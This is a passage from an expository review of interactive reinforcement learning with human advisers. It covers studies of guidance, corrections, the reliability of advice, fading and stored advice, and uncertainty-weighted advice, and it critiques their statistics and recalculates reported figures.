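They tested all these differences with one-tailed t-tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. This is lenient, but every difference in the table would also pass a two-tailed test at the usual 5 per cent level. A bigger problem is that the tests on Thomaz's own sessions treat ten sessions with one trainer as ten independent results. Those tests make it unlikely that lucky exploration explains the difference, but they can't show that another trainer would get the same benefit.

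The main weakness in the comparison between players is that they weren't randomly assigned to groups. Thomaz and Breazeal recruited additional people for the guided version, and only used random assignment in later online experiments. The unguided group had seventeen players, the same number who successfully taught Sophie in the first study, so it may consist of those earlier players. If so, the two groups read different instructions. The unguided players would also have had the misleading object rewards, and some of the guided group's advantage would come from removing them.

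Counting actions also leaves out the time spent waiting. With guidance, Sophie pauses for 1.5 seconds before each action, which adds just over nine minutes across 368 actions. If the unguided version had no such pause, guidance saved time only when each unguided action took more than about 1.2 seconds, including the delay for a reward. For Thomaz's own sessions, that threshold is about 2.4 seconds.

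### The Nao robot and the size of the task

Suay and Chernova compared guided and unguided learning in sorting plain and patterned magnets. They ran three trials in each condition, and Suay, who had practiced a lot beforehand, was the teacher in all of them.

He followed a fixed procedure. He rewarded each of the robot's first 20 actions and, in the guided trials, guided each one as well. After that, he stepped in only when the robot made a mistake, and then rewarded and guided the next five actions. Training ended when the robot could sort three objects into each cup without help.

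In the small version of the task, the robot's camera software labelled each object as plain or patterned, which gave 360 possible states. In the large version, the robot had to work with four measurements of the image, including its smoothness and the area of the object. This gave 6,480 possible states. These are the averages from Suay's table, with the savings recalculated:

| Average per trial | Small, rewards only | Small, with guidance | Saving | Large, rewards only | Large, with guidance | Saving |
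|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time in minutes | 18 | 14 | 22% | 55 | 31 | 44% |
| Actions | 134.7 | 82 | 39% | 366.7 | 201 | 45% |
| States explored | 22 | 11.3 | 48% | 68.7 | 42.7 | 38% |

Two of the percentages in Suay's text differ from these. He gives the time saving in the small version as 28 per cent, which is the four minutes saved divided by the guided time of 14 minutes instead of the unguided 18. He also writes that guidance reduced the number of states explored in that version by 51.5 per cent, but this is the share still explored with guidance.

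Suay concludes that guidance helps more as the number of states grows. The training times support this, but the reductions in states explored show the opposite trend. The reductions in actions differ by only six percentage points, which means little with three trials per condition.

Most of the apparent effect of size on the training time saved comes from how long the actions took. In the small version, an action took about 10.2 seconds on average with guidance and 8.0 seconds without. In the large version, the averages were almost equal, at 9.3 and 9.0 seconds. If guided and unguided actions had taken equally long in the small version too, guidance would have reduced training time there by 39 per cent, close to the 44 per cent in the large version.

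Guidance saved 166 actions in the large version and 53 in the smaller one. For someone guiding a slow robot, the number of actions saved may matter more than the percentage. But any method that cuts a fixed share of the actions will save more of them on a longer task.

The large version differed from the small one in more than size. A slight change in an object's position could change its measurements, so the same magnet could put the robot in different states. The robot treated plain green and plain yellow magnets as different kinds of object and had to learn separately where each belonged. It also kept making random choices for 100 steps instead of 50. Testing the effect of size alone would require adding states without adding noise or changing the exploration schedule.

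With so few trials, one bad trial could also change the result. If one of the three guided trials in the small version had taken 12 minutes longer, the guided average would have been 18 minutes and the time saving would have disappeared.

In both versions, the teacher's rewards added up to a positive total with guidance (17 in the small version and 58 in the large) and a negative total without it (−45 and −75). Suay attributes this to the unguided robot making more mistakes, which he had to punish. Guidance can speed up learning in two ways: the robot gets to the right action sooner, and the teacher has more to praise. Praise is more informative than criticism because it identifies a right action instead of only ruling out a wrong one.

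### Three ways to teach a robot to catch toy bugs

After teaching the robot himself, Suay ran a study with 31 other people. Six called themselves expert roboticists, and 11 had no background in robotics. The Nao had to clear hexbugs, small toys that crawl around on their own, off a table. It could pick up a bug with a magnet in its right hand, sweep one towards the pick-up spot with a brush in its left, or wait.

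Each person spent ten minutes on each of three teaching methods, and Suay varied the order between groups. One method was Thomaz and Breazeal's algorithm with rewards and guidance. In the second, *behaviour networks*, the person moved the robot's arms through a sequence, and the robot worked out which conditions had to hold before each action. In the third, *confidence-based autonomy*, the robot learned from examples which action suited each position of the bug, and asked for help when its confidence was low. The person then chose an action from the full list, and could also correct an earlier choice.

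On average, people taught picking up and sweeping most accurately with confidence-based autonomy. Rewards and guidance came second for both actions, and nobody managed to teach sweeping with behaviour networks.

The results for rewards and guidance were poor in absolute terms. Even the best-taught robot learned the right action in only about 22 per cent of possible positions. Waiting was right in 77 per cent, so a robot that never moved would have scored more than three times as high. Many people saw no improvement until the end of the ten minutes, and some stopped giving rewards or began to vary them in the hope of a better response.

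At least some of the gap comes from how the methods store what they learn. For rewards and guidance, Suay divided the camera image into 100 squares, and the robot had to learn the value of three actions in each square separately. A sweep took about five seconds and a pick-up about nine, so ten minutes allowed about 120 sweeps or 67 pick-ups. Most of the 300 combinations of square and action would have gone untried unless the robot spent most of its time waiting. Confidence-based autonomy grouped nearby positions, so one example could teach the robot what to do in a whole area.

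Suay reports that he and his colleagues could teach the task in ten minutes with any of the methods, so it was possible within the time limit. The study can't show whether people did better with confidence-based autonomy because the robot asked for help, because they could name an exact action, or because the robot generalised from examples. It also had no group that taught without guidance, so it doesn't measure how much time guidance saves.

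### Correcting each action before it happens

In *Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction* (2017), Senft, Baxter and colleagues later rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen and compared Thomaz and Breazeal's method with their own, SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), which gives the teacher much more control.

With SPARC, Sophie looks at an object or place to show what it is about to do, then waits two seconds. The person can let the action go ahead or right-click to choose a different one. The click can also tell Sophie to turn, which Thomaz and Breazeal's yellow square could not do. The person doesn't give any rewards. An action automatically earns 0.25 if the person lets it go ahead and 0.5 if the person chose it.

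Forty people taught Sophie three times with each method, and half started with SPARC. Each session lasted up to 25 minutes, and then Sophie tried to bake the cake alone while the researchers counted how many of six steps it completed.

SPARC produced better results in every session, whichever method people had used first. Its trainers also had fewer disasters and rated the work less demanding, and 38 of the 40 people preferred it. Only five people taught the whole task with rewards and guidance. Senft and colleagues counted 79 successes with SPARC, which would be about two thirds of its 120 sessions.

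In the first session, the median teaching time was 16.3 minutes with rewards and guidance and 9.0 minutes with SPARC. But most people who used rewards and guidance never succeeded in teaching the task, so their times mostly measure how long they tried before giving up or running out of time.

An expert's results are easier to interpret because every session succeeded. One of the researchers taught Sophie five times with each method, following the best strategy for each. Teaching took 4.5 minutes on average with rewards and guidance and 0.6 minutes with SPARC. Sophie reached a disaster state an average of 3.2 times per session with rewards and guidance and never with SPARC.

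At two seconds per action, 0.6 minutes is enough for about 18 actions, hardly more than one pass through the recipe, so the expert was in effect demonstrating the task once. Senft and colleagues concede that the robot could have replayed the commands, although their algorithm also removes loops from the demonstration and lets Sophie continue from any state along the way. In a later paper, *Toward Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Partial States for Social HRI*, they add that this version did not generalise between states and was unsuitable for large or unpredictable environments.

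The learning rule also put rewards and guidance at a disadvantage. Senft and colleagues replaced the usual Q-learning update with this one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum here is over the actions b in the state Sophie has just left, whereas in Q-learning it is over the actions in the new state. As a result, value never passes back from one state to the one before it. When Sophie finishes the cake, the reward raises the value of only the final action, and a correct earlier step gains value only if the player praises it. This hardly matters with SPARC because every step earns a reward automatically.

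Senft and colleagues chose this rule so that anything Sophie learned had to come from the teacher. They attributed the failures largely to inconsistent rewards for correct actions. With ordinary Q-learning, the reward for finishing a cake would gradually have made up for some of the missing praise. The rule may help explain why so few people succeeded with a method that had worked for nearly everyone in Thomaz and Breazeal's studies. Another likely reason, which Senft and colleagues give, is that their participants knew less about machine learning.

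The study is good evidence that people can teach a short, predictable task quickly if they control every action and don't have to remember to give rewards. It doesn't show which advantage mattered more. Senft and colleagues could have tested this by adding automatic rewards to the guided version, or by having people using SPARC give the rewards themselves.

SPARC has since worked in a much larger task. In *From Evaluating to Teaching*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues describe a robot with 655 possible actions that learned to support children in an educational game. After 25 sessions with children, or about an hour and a half of teaching, the mix of actions it chose on its own was similar to the mix it had chosen under supervision. The study compared this robot with a supervised one and a passive one, but not with one that learned without a teacher's control, so it doesn't show how much faster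 this way of teaching was.

### Fewer options, better choices or more input?

A click on an object can speed up learning in at least three ways. It shortens the list of actions, points to a good action, and gives the agent more help.

Filtering an agent's actions helps only if the filter is more likely to remove a bad action than a good one. Suppose one action in ten is right, and a filter keeps two at random. The right action survives one time in five, and the agent then picks it half the time, so its chance of choosing correctly is still one in ten.

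But this may not require a person. Some actions are nearly always useless, and a programmer could rule them out before training starts. None of the studies above included such a fixed filter. An experiment could compare three agents: one with no filter, one with a fixed filter, and one guided by a person as it learns. Any advantage of the person over the fixed filter would come from choosing well at the right moment.

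In another test with the Nao robot, a program could click on the same rectangles as the teacher, equally often but in random order. If the robot learned just as fast, the teacher's choices would not have mattered. The robot suits this test because each click left it with two to five actions. The test would reveal less in Sophie's Kitchen, where a click usually leaves only one action.

The effect of the amount of human input is harder to separate from the other factors. Thomaz gave her guided agents about 93 rewards each, plus the clicks. In the 28-action sequence from her thesis, a click could help with 18 actions. If the proportion was similar in her shortened task, she made about 60 clicks per agent. Each guided agent then received about 152 messages, counting both rewards and clicks, while her unguided agents received about 152 rewards. On this rough estimate, the guided agents learned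 in fewer actions from the same number of messages, so a larger total amount of input doesn't explain the result, although they did receive more help per action.

Players who have a separate button for guidance may stop using rewards to point at things, which would give their agents cleaner rewards to learn from. This could explain some of the faster learning by the players' agents, but not by Thomaz's, because she rewarded hers in the same way in both conditions. To check, an experimenter could give some players a guidance button that draws the yellow square but has no effect on Sophie. If their agents also learned faster than those of players without the button, cleaner rewards would be the likely reason.

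People generally sent fewer messages with SPARC than with rewards and guidance, although the difference was clear in only two of the six sessions. The agent also counted it as approval whenever Sophie proposed an action and the person watching did nothing, so people taught it more than the number of messages suggests.

Suay's study with 31 people gives only weak evidence that more input helps the robot learn. The correlation between the number of rewards people gave and how much the robot learned was 0.35. For the number of examples in confidence-based autonomy, it was 0.64. Suay interprets these as 35 and 64 per cent of the improvement, but shared variation is usually measured by the square of the correlation, which gives 12 and 41 per cent. Neither correlation shows that more input caused better results, since people who understood the method may have both taught more and taught better.

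An experimenter can control the amount of input by giving every teacher the same number of messages to use for either rewards or guidance. Another approach is to vary the amount and timing of help, as *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did with a robot arm that learned to pick up a cube. The arm's final success rate was 61 per cent without help and 100 per cent with help at every opportunity. It also reached 100 per cent when it timed its requests by its own progress, which took only about half as many. With requests at random moments, it learned more slowly and less steadily than with timed ones. Comparing random and timed requests isolates the value of good timing, provided the robot gets the same number of answers either way.

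## How reliable are human advisers, and what does bad advice cost?

People who know a task give much more accurate advice about what a fast-moving agent should do next than about what it has just done. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared these two kinds of advice in a trial with 20 university students who had no machine learning experience.

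### Advice about the next action and the last one

The students helped an agent learn mountain car, in which a car has to get out of a valley. A five-minute introduction first taught them the solution, which is to drive as far up one slope as possible, then turn and accelerate the other way. Ten students recommended the car's next move by pressing a key for left or right, and the car always followed the recommendation. The other ten approved or disapproved of its last move, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1. Everyone had half a second per step to respond, but they could adjust that time or choose not to respond. They stopped when they thought the car had learned the task or when they no longer wanted to continue.

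Bignold and colleagues scored each response against the best policy, which is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. The recommendations were right almost twice as often as the judgements. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, the judgements were at best right slightly more than half the time, about as often as a coin toss would be. The students who gave recommendations also helped on more than twice as many steps as those who gave judgements, and on almost twice as large a share of the steps they saw.

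The difference in accuracy is far too large to be chance, but the evidence about engagement is weaker. The students responded on only 9.15 steps on average, so each person's figures are based on only a few key presses. Bignold and colleagues also set their significance threshold at 0.1146, the exact p-value of one of their own results. At the usual 5 per cent level, the difference in the number of steps is significant (p = 0.037), but the difference in the share of steps is not (p = 0.11).

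Bignold and colleagues think the judgements were so poor because they arrived late. The best move usually stays the same for many steps, so a late "left" is still right unless the car has just turned round. A late judgement, however, is applied to a later move than the one the student meant. An untrained car chooses almost at random from three moves (left, right and no acceleration), only one of which is right. Even if a student judged one move perfectly, that judgement would be correct for the next move only five times in nine. The locations of the errors support this explanation. Wrong recommendations clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best move changes, while wrong judgements followed no obvious pattern.

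The students may also have been too generous. About 66 per cent of their judgements were positive, close to the 70 per cent for rewards in Sophie's Kitchen. If only one move in three is right, someone who judges every move and approves of two thirds of them must misjudge at least a third. But the students chose when to respond, and some may have waited for a good move.

All the students knew the solution, so the trial measured how well people deliver advice in time, not how often they know the right answer. The two groups also saw different driving, because the cars that took recommendations built up more speed and reached more of the track. Students responded most often near the track's edges, which a car reaches only once it is doing well. Perhaps people kept recommending moves because they could see their advice working.

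### How the learner's behaviour changes the advice

Thomaz and Breazeal tested whether Sophie would get better guidance if it showed which actions it was considering. In an online version of the game, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each of its top-rated actions before choosing one. A player who saw it look at the bowl, the tray and the eggs could tell that it rated several actions about equally. When only one action stood out, Sophie moved on quickly.

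They compared 53 players, some with this gaze behaviour and some without. The share of guidance that came when Sophie had three or more top-rated actions was 36 per cent without gaze and 48 per cent with it. The share that came when it had three or fewer was 85 per cent without gaze and 79 per cent with it. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because moments with exactly three actions count in both. Subtracting the overlap gives a clearer picture:

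| Top-rated actions | Share of guidance without gaze | Share of guidance with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

Players who saw the gaze therefore gave a larger share of their guidance when Sophie had several options and a smaller share when it had one or two. The statistical evidence is modest, because Thomaz and Breazeal used one-tailed tests, and the rise from 36 to 48 per cent would narrowly miss significance at the 5 per cent level in a two-tailed test.

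Gaze also changed how long players had to respond. Sophie could spend up to five seconds looking at five objects but only one second looking at one, while the version without gaze always waited the same amount of time. Players may have given more guidance because they had more time. An experimenter could test this by giving another group the same pauses without the gaze. The result is also about when people gave guidance, and doesn't establish whether Sophie learned faster.

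Thomaz and Breazeal also studied visible behaviour in a physical robot, Leonardo, though its task didn't involve reinforcement learning. People taught it the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. For nine people, Leonardo looked at the buttons they pointed to and shrugged when it was confused. For another nine, it mostly looked straight ahead and showed what it had understood only when they asked. People in the first group asked it to point to a button 1.4 times on average, compared with 6.9 times in the second group. If someone in the first group wanted to name the blue button and saw the robot staring at the red one, they could name the red one instead.

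The task took an average of 105 seconds with the expressive robot and 176 with the other, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.082). In sessions with at least two errors, the averages were 112 and 293 seconds, and the difference was highly significant. Judging from the averages, this second comparison involved only six people in one group and four in the other. It also selected sessions by their number of errors, which the robot's behaviour could have influenced.

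### What makes a good teacher

Researchers often replace the human adviser with a program so that they can control exactly how often the advice is wrong. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, did this with a simulated robot that has to wipe both sides of a table and move a cup out of the way. The robot has seven actions. It receives a reward of 1 when the table is clean and −1 for a mistake that ends the attempt, such as reaching for the cup while holding the sponge. Every other step gives a reward of −0.01.

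Cruz and colleagues first trained 100 agents without help and then used some of them as teachers. The agent that earned the most reward wasn't the best teacher. That agent, a specialist that nearly always took the shorter of two routes, averaged 0.11 points per attempt. A "polymath" agent that had explored both routes about equally averaged roughly zero. Yet the polymath's learners improved faster and ended up with more reward than the specialist's learners, which did only slightly better than learners without a teacher.

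The specialist had never visited some of the states where its learners needed help. A human expert could have the same weakness, since someone who always does a job well gets little practice at recovering from a beginner's mistakes. But Cruz and colleagues tested only one teacher of each kind, so the size of the difference may depend on those particular agents.

They then varied the teacher's *consistency*, meaning how often its advice was right, and the learner's *obedience*, meaning how often it followed the advice. The teacher gave advice on a quarter of the steps. With a consistency of 0.75, learners did no better than they would have alone, and the result at 0.8 was hardly different. At 0.95, they did nearly as well as with perfect advice. More frequent advice made little difference, and at a consistency of 0.75 it slightly reduced the reward.

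Small changes in consistency matter so much because errors accumulate over an attempt, and in the cleaning task a single wrong suggestion can end it. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, the learner has a 25 per cent chance of receiving advice at each step, and it always follows that advice. If the advice is right 75 per cent of the time, the learner receives no wrong suggestions in only 28 per cent of attempts. That share rises to 36 per cent if the advice is right 80 per cent of the time, and to 78 per cent if it is right 95 per cent of the time.

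When a teacher's advice was often wrong, learners that followed it only a quarter of the time did much better than learners that always followed it. When the advice was perfect, learners that followed it a quarter of the time still collected much more reward than learners without advice.

### When following advice stops paying

The accuracy an adviser needs depends on how good the agent already is. Suppose an agent has four actions, one of which is right. At the start of training it chooses at random and is right 25 per cent of the time, so it benefits from any adviser who is right more often than that. Late in training it knows the right action but still chooses at random 10 per cent of the time (ε = 0.1), so it is right 92.5 per cent of the time. An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time now makes it worse.

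The kind of mistake the adviser makes also matters. Suppose the right action is worth 12, two of the wrong ones are worth 9, and the last is worth 0 because it ends the attempt. To improve the agent's average result, the adviser needs to be more accurate than this:

| Stage of training | Agent's own accuracy | Needed if the adviser's mistakes are random | Needed if the adviser's mistakes are always the worst action |
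|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Late | 92.5% | 92.5% | 96.25% |

This may partly explain the results of Cruz and colleagues. Their learners had seven actions and also explored with ε at 0.1, so once well trained, they would pick their best-rated action about 91 per cent of the time. Advice that was right 80 per cent of the time could help them only early in training, while advice that was right 95 per cent of the time could still prevent some of their random mistakes later.

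The thresholds in the table apply to single choices and don't measure coverage, which is whether the agent tries the right action in every state. An obedient agent still does so if its adviser is right 75 per cent of the time and the errors are random slips. But if the adviser is always wrong in a quarter of the states, like the person who doesn't know about the second tap, the agent never tries the right action in those states. Bignold's students, who knew the solution, probably made mostly random slips.

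An agent can hedge by following only some of the advice. If it obeys with probability o, the adviser is right with probability p, and the agent's own choice is right with probability q, then its chance of choosing correctly is

o × p + (1 − o) × q

The agent's accuracy always lies between p and q. An agent that knew both numbers would always obey if p were higher and never obey if q were higher. When it doesn't know them, obeying only some of the time limits the damage. If the adviser is right 60 per cent of the time, the late-stage agent is also right 60 per cent of the time if it always obeys, but 84 per cent if it obeys a quarter of the time.

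Human advisers, however, dislike an agent that ignores them at random. Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues ran two studies for *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, with 24 and 30 people who were new to machine learning. Each person used the arrow keys to guide four agents through a maze in Minecraft. One agent followed each instruction for one step, one followed it for five steps, one waited two seconds before obeying, and one obeyed with a probability of 60 per cent.

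People found the unreliable agent by far the most frustrating, and it also earned the least reward. When explaining their frustration, 67 per cent of participants in the first study and 50 per cent in the second mentioned whether an agent followed their advice. In the first study, people gave less advice to the agents they met later in the session, except to the unreliable one. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that its behaviour kept people engaged even though it frustrated them.

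They recommend that agents follow advice as closely as possible. This conflicts with the simulations by Cruz and colleagues, in which disobedience was useful, but a simulated teacher can't become annoyed or give up. People might tolerate an agent better if it rejected advice only when the advice contradicted something it had learned, and showed them why. Neither group tested this.

### Working out when the adviser is wrong

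An agent that could estimate its adviser's accuracy could use that estimate to decide when to follow advice. Policy shaping, the method of Griffith and colleagues, needs such an estimate but uses one number for the whole task. That number can be misleading if the adviser's accuracy varies between states.

For example, suppose a person's labels are right 95 per cent of the time in nine states and 20 per cent of the time in a tenth, for an average of 87.5 per cent. Policy shaping that uses this average multiplies an action's odds by 7 for each "right" label. In the tenth state, it should divide the odds by 4, because most labels there are wrong.

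*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz) proposed a framework for describing how learning methods deal with imperfect teachers, and an algorithm, REPaIR, for feedback that is sometimes wrong. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) distinguishes teachers who stop paying attention from teachers who misunderstand the task. For the first problem, it presents algorithms that take advantage of feedback while the person is there. For the second, it estimates which combinations of state and action receive incorrect feedback, so that the agent need not distrust everything else the person has taught because of one misunderstanding.

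Estimating an adviser's accuracy takes a lot of evidence. If an agent checks 20 pieces of advice and finds 16 right, the adviser's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. Bignold's students gave only about nine responses each, and estimating accuracy separately for each state leaves even fewer responses per estimate.

The agent also has to judge whether the advice was right. It can compare the advised action with its Q-values, but these are inaccurate early in training, when it needs the most help. If it has always followed advice, it may have no experience of other actions to compare with the advised one. Contradictory advice in the same state is an earlier warning sign, but the agent can't use it to detect an adviser who is consistently wrong.

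### Letting the adviser's influence fade

Fading requires no estimate of the adviser's accuracy because it assumes that the agent will eventually become better than its adviser. Cruz and colleagues suggest high obedience at first, less as the agent gains experience, and more again if it enters unfamiliar territory and its reward drops, but they did not test this.

The right speed for phasing out advice depends on the adviser, as with the fading weight in PIES. Suppose the agent with four actions improves steadily from 25 to 92.5 per cent accuracy over 100 attempts. After about 22 attempts it overtakes an adviser who is right 40 per cent of the time, and after about 81 it overtakes one who is right 80 per cent of the time. A schedule that suits the better adviser would have the agent follow the worse one for nearly 60 attempts too long.

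Fading out old advice matters more when an agent stores it. In the mountain car trial, a wrong recommendation affected only one step, but Bignold and colleagues point out that an agent that remembers advice and applies it to similar states can repeat the same mistake many times. They describe one such system that relies less and less on old advice unless the person gives new advice.

### Attaching a degree of certainty to advice

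Advisers often know which of their suggestions are guesses, but a key press doesn't convey this. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) represents each piece of advice as an *opinion* made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1.

The test task is a frozen lake, a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The adviser rates a square from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good). The system sets the uncertainty, then divides the rest of a total of 1 between belief and disbelief according to the rating. For example, an uncertainty of 0.2 leaves 0.8, which a rating of +1 divides into a belief of 0.6 and a disbelief of 0.2.

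The system then adjusts the agent's probability of moving onto that square. For an agent that attaches no uncertainty to its own policy, the rule that Dagenais and David use simplifies to

new odds = old odds × (1 − d) / (1 − b)

Finally, it rescales the probabilities of all the moves so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to move in any of four directions, so the odds of moving down are 1 to 3. The adviser rates the square below as −2, with an uncertainty of 0.5. Disbelief is 0.5 and belief is 0, so the odds halve to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14 per cent. After rescaling, the agent moves down 16 per cent of the time and in each of the other directions 28 per cent. With an uncertainty of 0.8, it would move down 22 per cent of the time. With no uncertainty, it would never move down, so the advice would work as an action filter.

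People may find it hard to put a number on their own uncertainty, so Dagenais and David recommend calculating it. On the lake, for instance, the uncertainty can increase with the adviser's distance from the square.

Tests of the method used a 12-by-12 grid in which about a fifth of the squares were holes. The adviser gave all the advice before training, and the agent learned by a policy-gradient method instead of Q-learning. In one set of tests, a single person rated either 10 or 5 per cent of the squares.

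Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, applied the method to model transformations, which are rules that software engineers use to change structured descriptions of a system. The agent learns which rules to apply and in what order. The test was again a 12-by-12 frozen lake, now built from such rules, and one of the two authors acted as the human adviser. These are the average numbers of successes in 10,000 attempts:

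| Uncertainty | 2024, 10% of squares | 2024, 5% of squares | 2025, 10% of squares | 2025, 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,908 | 7,576 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,608 | 4,657 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 4,727 | 1,718 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 2,738 | 1,360 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,908 | 629 | 1,126 | 1,109 |
| No advice | 607 | 607 | 698 | 698 |

In the 2024 tests, a simulated adviser that rated every square produced a similar decline, from 9,386 successes to 1,454. In 2025, the benefit of advice was statistically significant up to an uncertainty of 0.4 but not at 0.6 or above. At 0.6, the agent with human advice on 10 per cent of the squares succeeded five times as often as the one without advice. Even this large difference was not significant over 30 runs, which suggests that the results varied enormously from run to run.

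Dagenais and David conclude that even uncertain advice can help, but the adviser in these tests was not really uncertain. The person could see the whole map, and the researchers changed the uncertainty setting without changing the advice. The table therefore shows what happens when an agent gives less weight to mostly correct advice, not whether stated uncertainty protects an agent from bad advice. To test that, researchers would need advisers who make real mistakes, and would have to check whether they were less certain when wrong.

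The 2024 tests with two human advisers were somewhat more realistic. Each adviser had a position in one corner of the grid and gave less certain advice about squares farther from it. When each rated 10 per cent of the squares, the agent succeeded 7,552 times with advisers at the start and the goal, and 4,925 times with advisers in the other two corners. Dagenais and David explain that the first arrangement gave the agent more certain advice where it mattered most. They also note that people with a limited number of ratings tend to use them on squares they are sure about, so these tests also provide little evidence about wrong advice.

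If an adviser states even a little uncertainty, a wrong rating would not rule out a move completely. For example, if the adviser rates a safe square as a hole with an uncertainty of 0.1, the agent would at first still move there about once in every 24 opportunities.

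## How can a small amount of advice go further?

If an agent follows a suggestion once and then forgets it, most of the person's effort is wasted. An action that brings no reward, like Sophie picking up the flour, doesn't become more likely after a single suggestion. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* that a student may also not master an advised action by performing it once if the task is noisy. Their agents could choose to explore, ask for advice or reuse earlier advice, and they did significantly better than agents that couldn't reuse advice.

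### Advice that keeps going

*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) treats advice like a push that sets an object moving until friction stops it. When a person says "right", the agent moves right for a set number of steps, then goes back to choosing for itself. Lower friction makes the agent follow the advice for more steps.

The agent also stores "right" for the state in which the person spoke and for every state it passes through while the push lasts, unless that state already has an entry. Whenever it returns to one of these states, it goes right again. If the person later gives different advice there, it replaces the old advice. In all other states the agent uses Bayesian Q-learning.

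To set the friction, a designer multiplies the desired time between instructions by the number of steps the agent takes per second. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with two to eight seconds. If the agent takes two steps per second and the designer chooses three seconds, each instruction lasts six steps.

Krening and Feigh tested the method in a Minecraft game where the agent has to find an injured person and take him to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak. When each piece of advice lasted five steps, "down" and then "right" were enough for the agent to finish in ten steps on every attempt. That route ran right beside the radiation. With four instructions, the agent stayed further away from it, but took 12 steps and scored 100 instead of 102. Krening and Feigh are happy with the lower score because they wanted people to be able to decide how the agent does the task.

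The drawback is that the agent never overrules stored advice. In states with stored advice, an action filter leaves the agent only one action, even after the person has gone. Krening and Feigh chose this design because they had found that people get frustrated when an agent follows advice only some of the time.

Extending advice typically fails when the agent keeps following it in a place where it no longer fits. In one simulation, a program had the right advice for every square but gave it on only 20 per cent of steps. Agents that followed each instruction for five steps did better at first than agents that followed it for one, but later they did worse. They had followed some instructions as far as a wall, stored them for that square, and kept walking into the wall. Krening and Feigh argue that a person would notice and quickly correct this. That is probably true if the person is watching,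 but extending advice is meant to save people the time they would spend watching.

In the human study, 24 people each trained two agents by voice, one with Newtonian Action Advice and one with policy shaping. They gave the first agent directions and praised or criticized the second in their own words, which software classified as positive or negative. The Newtonian Action Advice agent took less time to train, earned more reward and needed fewer steps. People also found it less frustrating and more intelligent, and thought it was clearer how it used their input. The number of remarks did not differ significantly between the two methods, so each remark seems to have had more effect with Newtonian Action Advice.

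I don't think this shows that the friction was responsible, because one agent received guidance and the other received only feedback. A better test would give people the same agent twice, once with lasting advice and once with advice that expires after a single step.

### Stored advice that fades

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, also had the agent store advice, but made it less likely to follow that advice over time. The agent always follows a new recommendation. When it later returns to the same state, it follows the stored recommendation with a probability that starts at 80 per cent and falls by 5 per cent after each attempt at the task. If the fall is proportional, the probability is about 29 per cent after 20 attempts.

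They tested this on mountain car with simulated advisers. One was modelled on the students from their earlier trial, so it was right 95 per cent of the time and available on 47 per cent of steps. An agent that always followed this adviser's stored advice learned quickly at first but then got stuck. The advice covered about 255 states, so a 5 per cent error rate left about 13 wrong recommendations, which the car met again on every attempt. Eventually it couldn't build up enough speed to leave the valley.

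With fading, the agent learned the task almost immediately. Its adviser gave advice 255 times per experiment, compared with 134,590 times for an agent that did not store recommendations. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the second figure assumes that the adviser keeps helping at the same rate long after the car can drive. When the adviser was right only 47 per cent of the time, storing advice did harm, because the agent followed bad recommendations far more often than one that did not store them.

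Bignold and colleagues then let the adviser attach a condition to the advice, as in "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right". Before acting, the agent shows the adviser its current state and the action it intends to take. If the adviser disagrees, the agent also shows the state that led to the rule behind that action. The adviser identifies a difference between the two states and gives the right action for the current one, which the agent stores as an exception to the old rule. The adviser therefore never has to look through all the rules.

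In mountain car, two rules helped the agent as much as 254 separate recommendations. In a simulated driving task, two rules matched 232 recommendations. But writing a rule takes more effort than pressing a key. If a key press takes half a second and a rule takes a minute to think out, two rules take 120 seconds, almost as long as the 127 seconds for 254 key presses. The experiments used a simulated adviser that had its rules from the start, and Bignold and colleagues say they did not investigate the time and effort a person would need.

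Incomplete knowledge was a problem for both versions. Agents whose adviser knew only what to do at the bottom of the valley did worse than an agent with no help. Bignold and colleagues suspect that the advice faded too slowly.

### Advice tied to an object

People seldom describe a state when they explain something. For example, they say Mario should jump on enemies, without mentioning his speed or how many blocks away the enemy is. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2016) used such sentences as given in *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, linking each action to a kind of object. Unlike object guidance, this advice also names the action. The agent follows the advice a set number of times wherever it meets the object, then relies on its own experience.

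People gave advice for a Mario game, one action for each object. After 400 trials, agents given the best of this advice fell into about 16 per cent of the chasms they met, while agents without advice fell into 34 per cent. Agents given deliberately bad advice also ended up at 34 per cent, so they had recovered from it. A typical person's advice may have helped less than the best advice did.

Advice of this kind fails where the object's position matters. Jumping to the right was good advice when a Goomba, a walking enemy, was to Mario's right and neither too close nor too far away, but bad advice when the Goomba was above him. The agent learned the difference only by jumping at the wrong moment, and such mistakes may be too risky for a physical robot.

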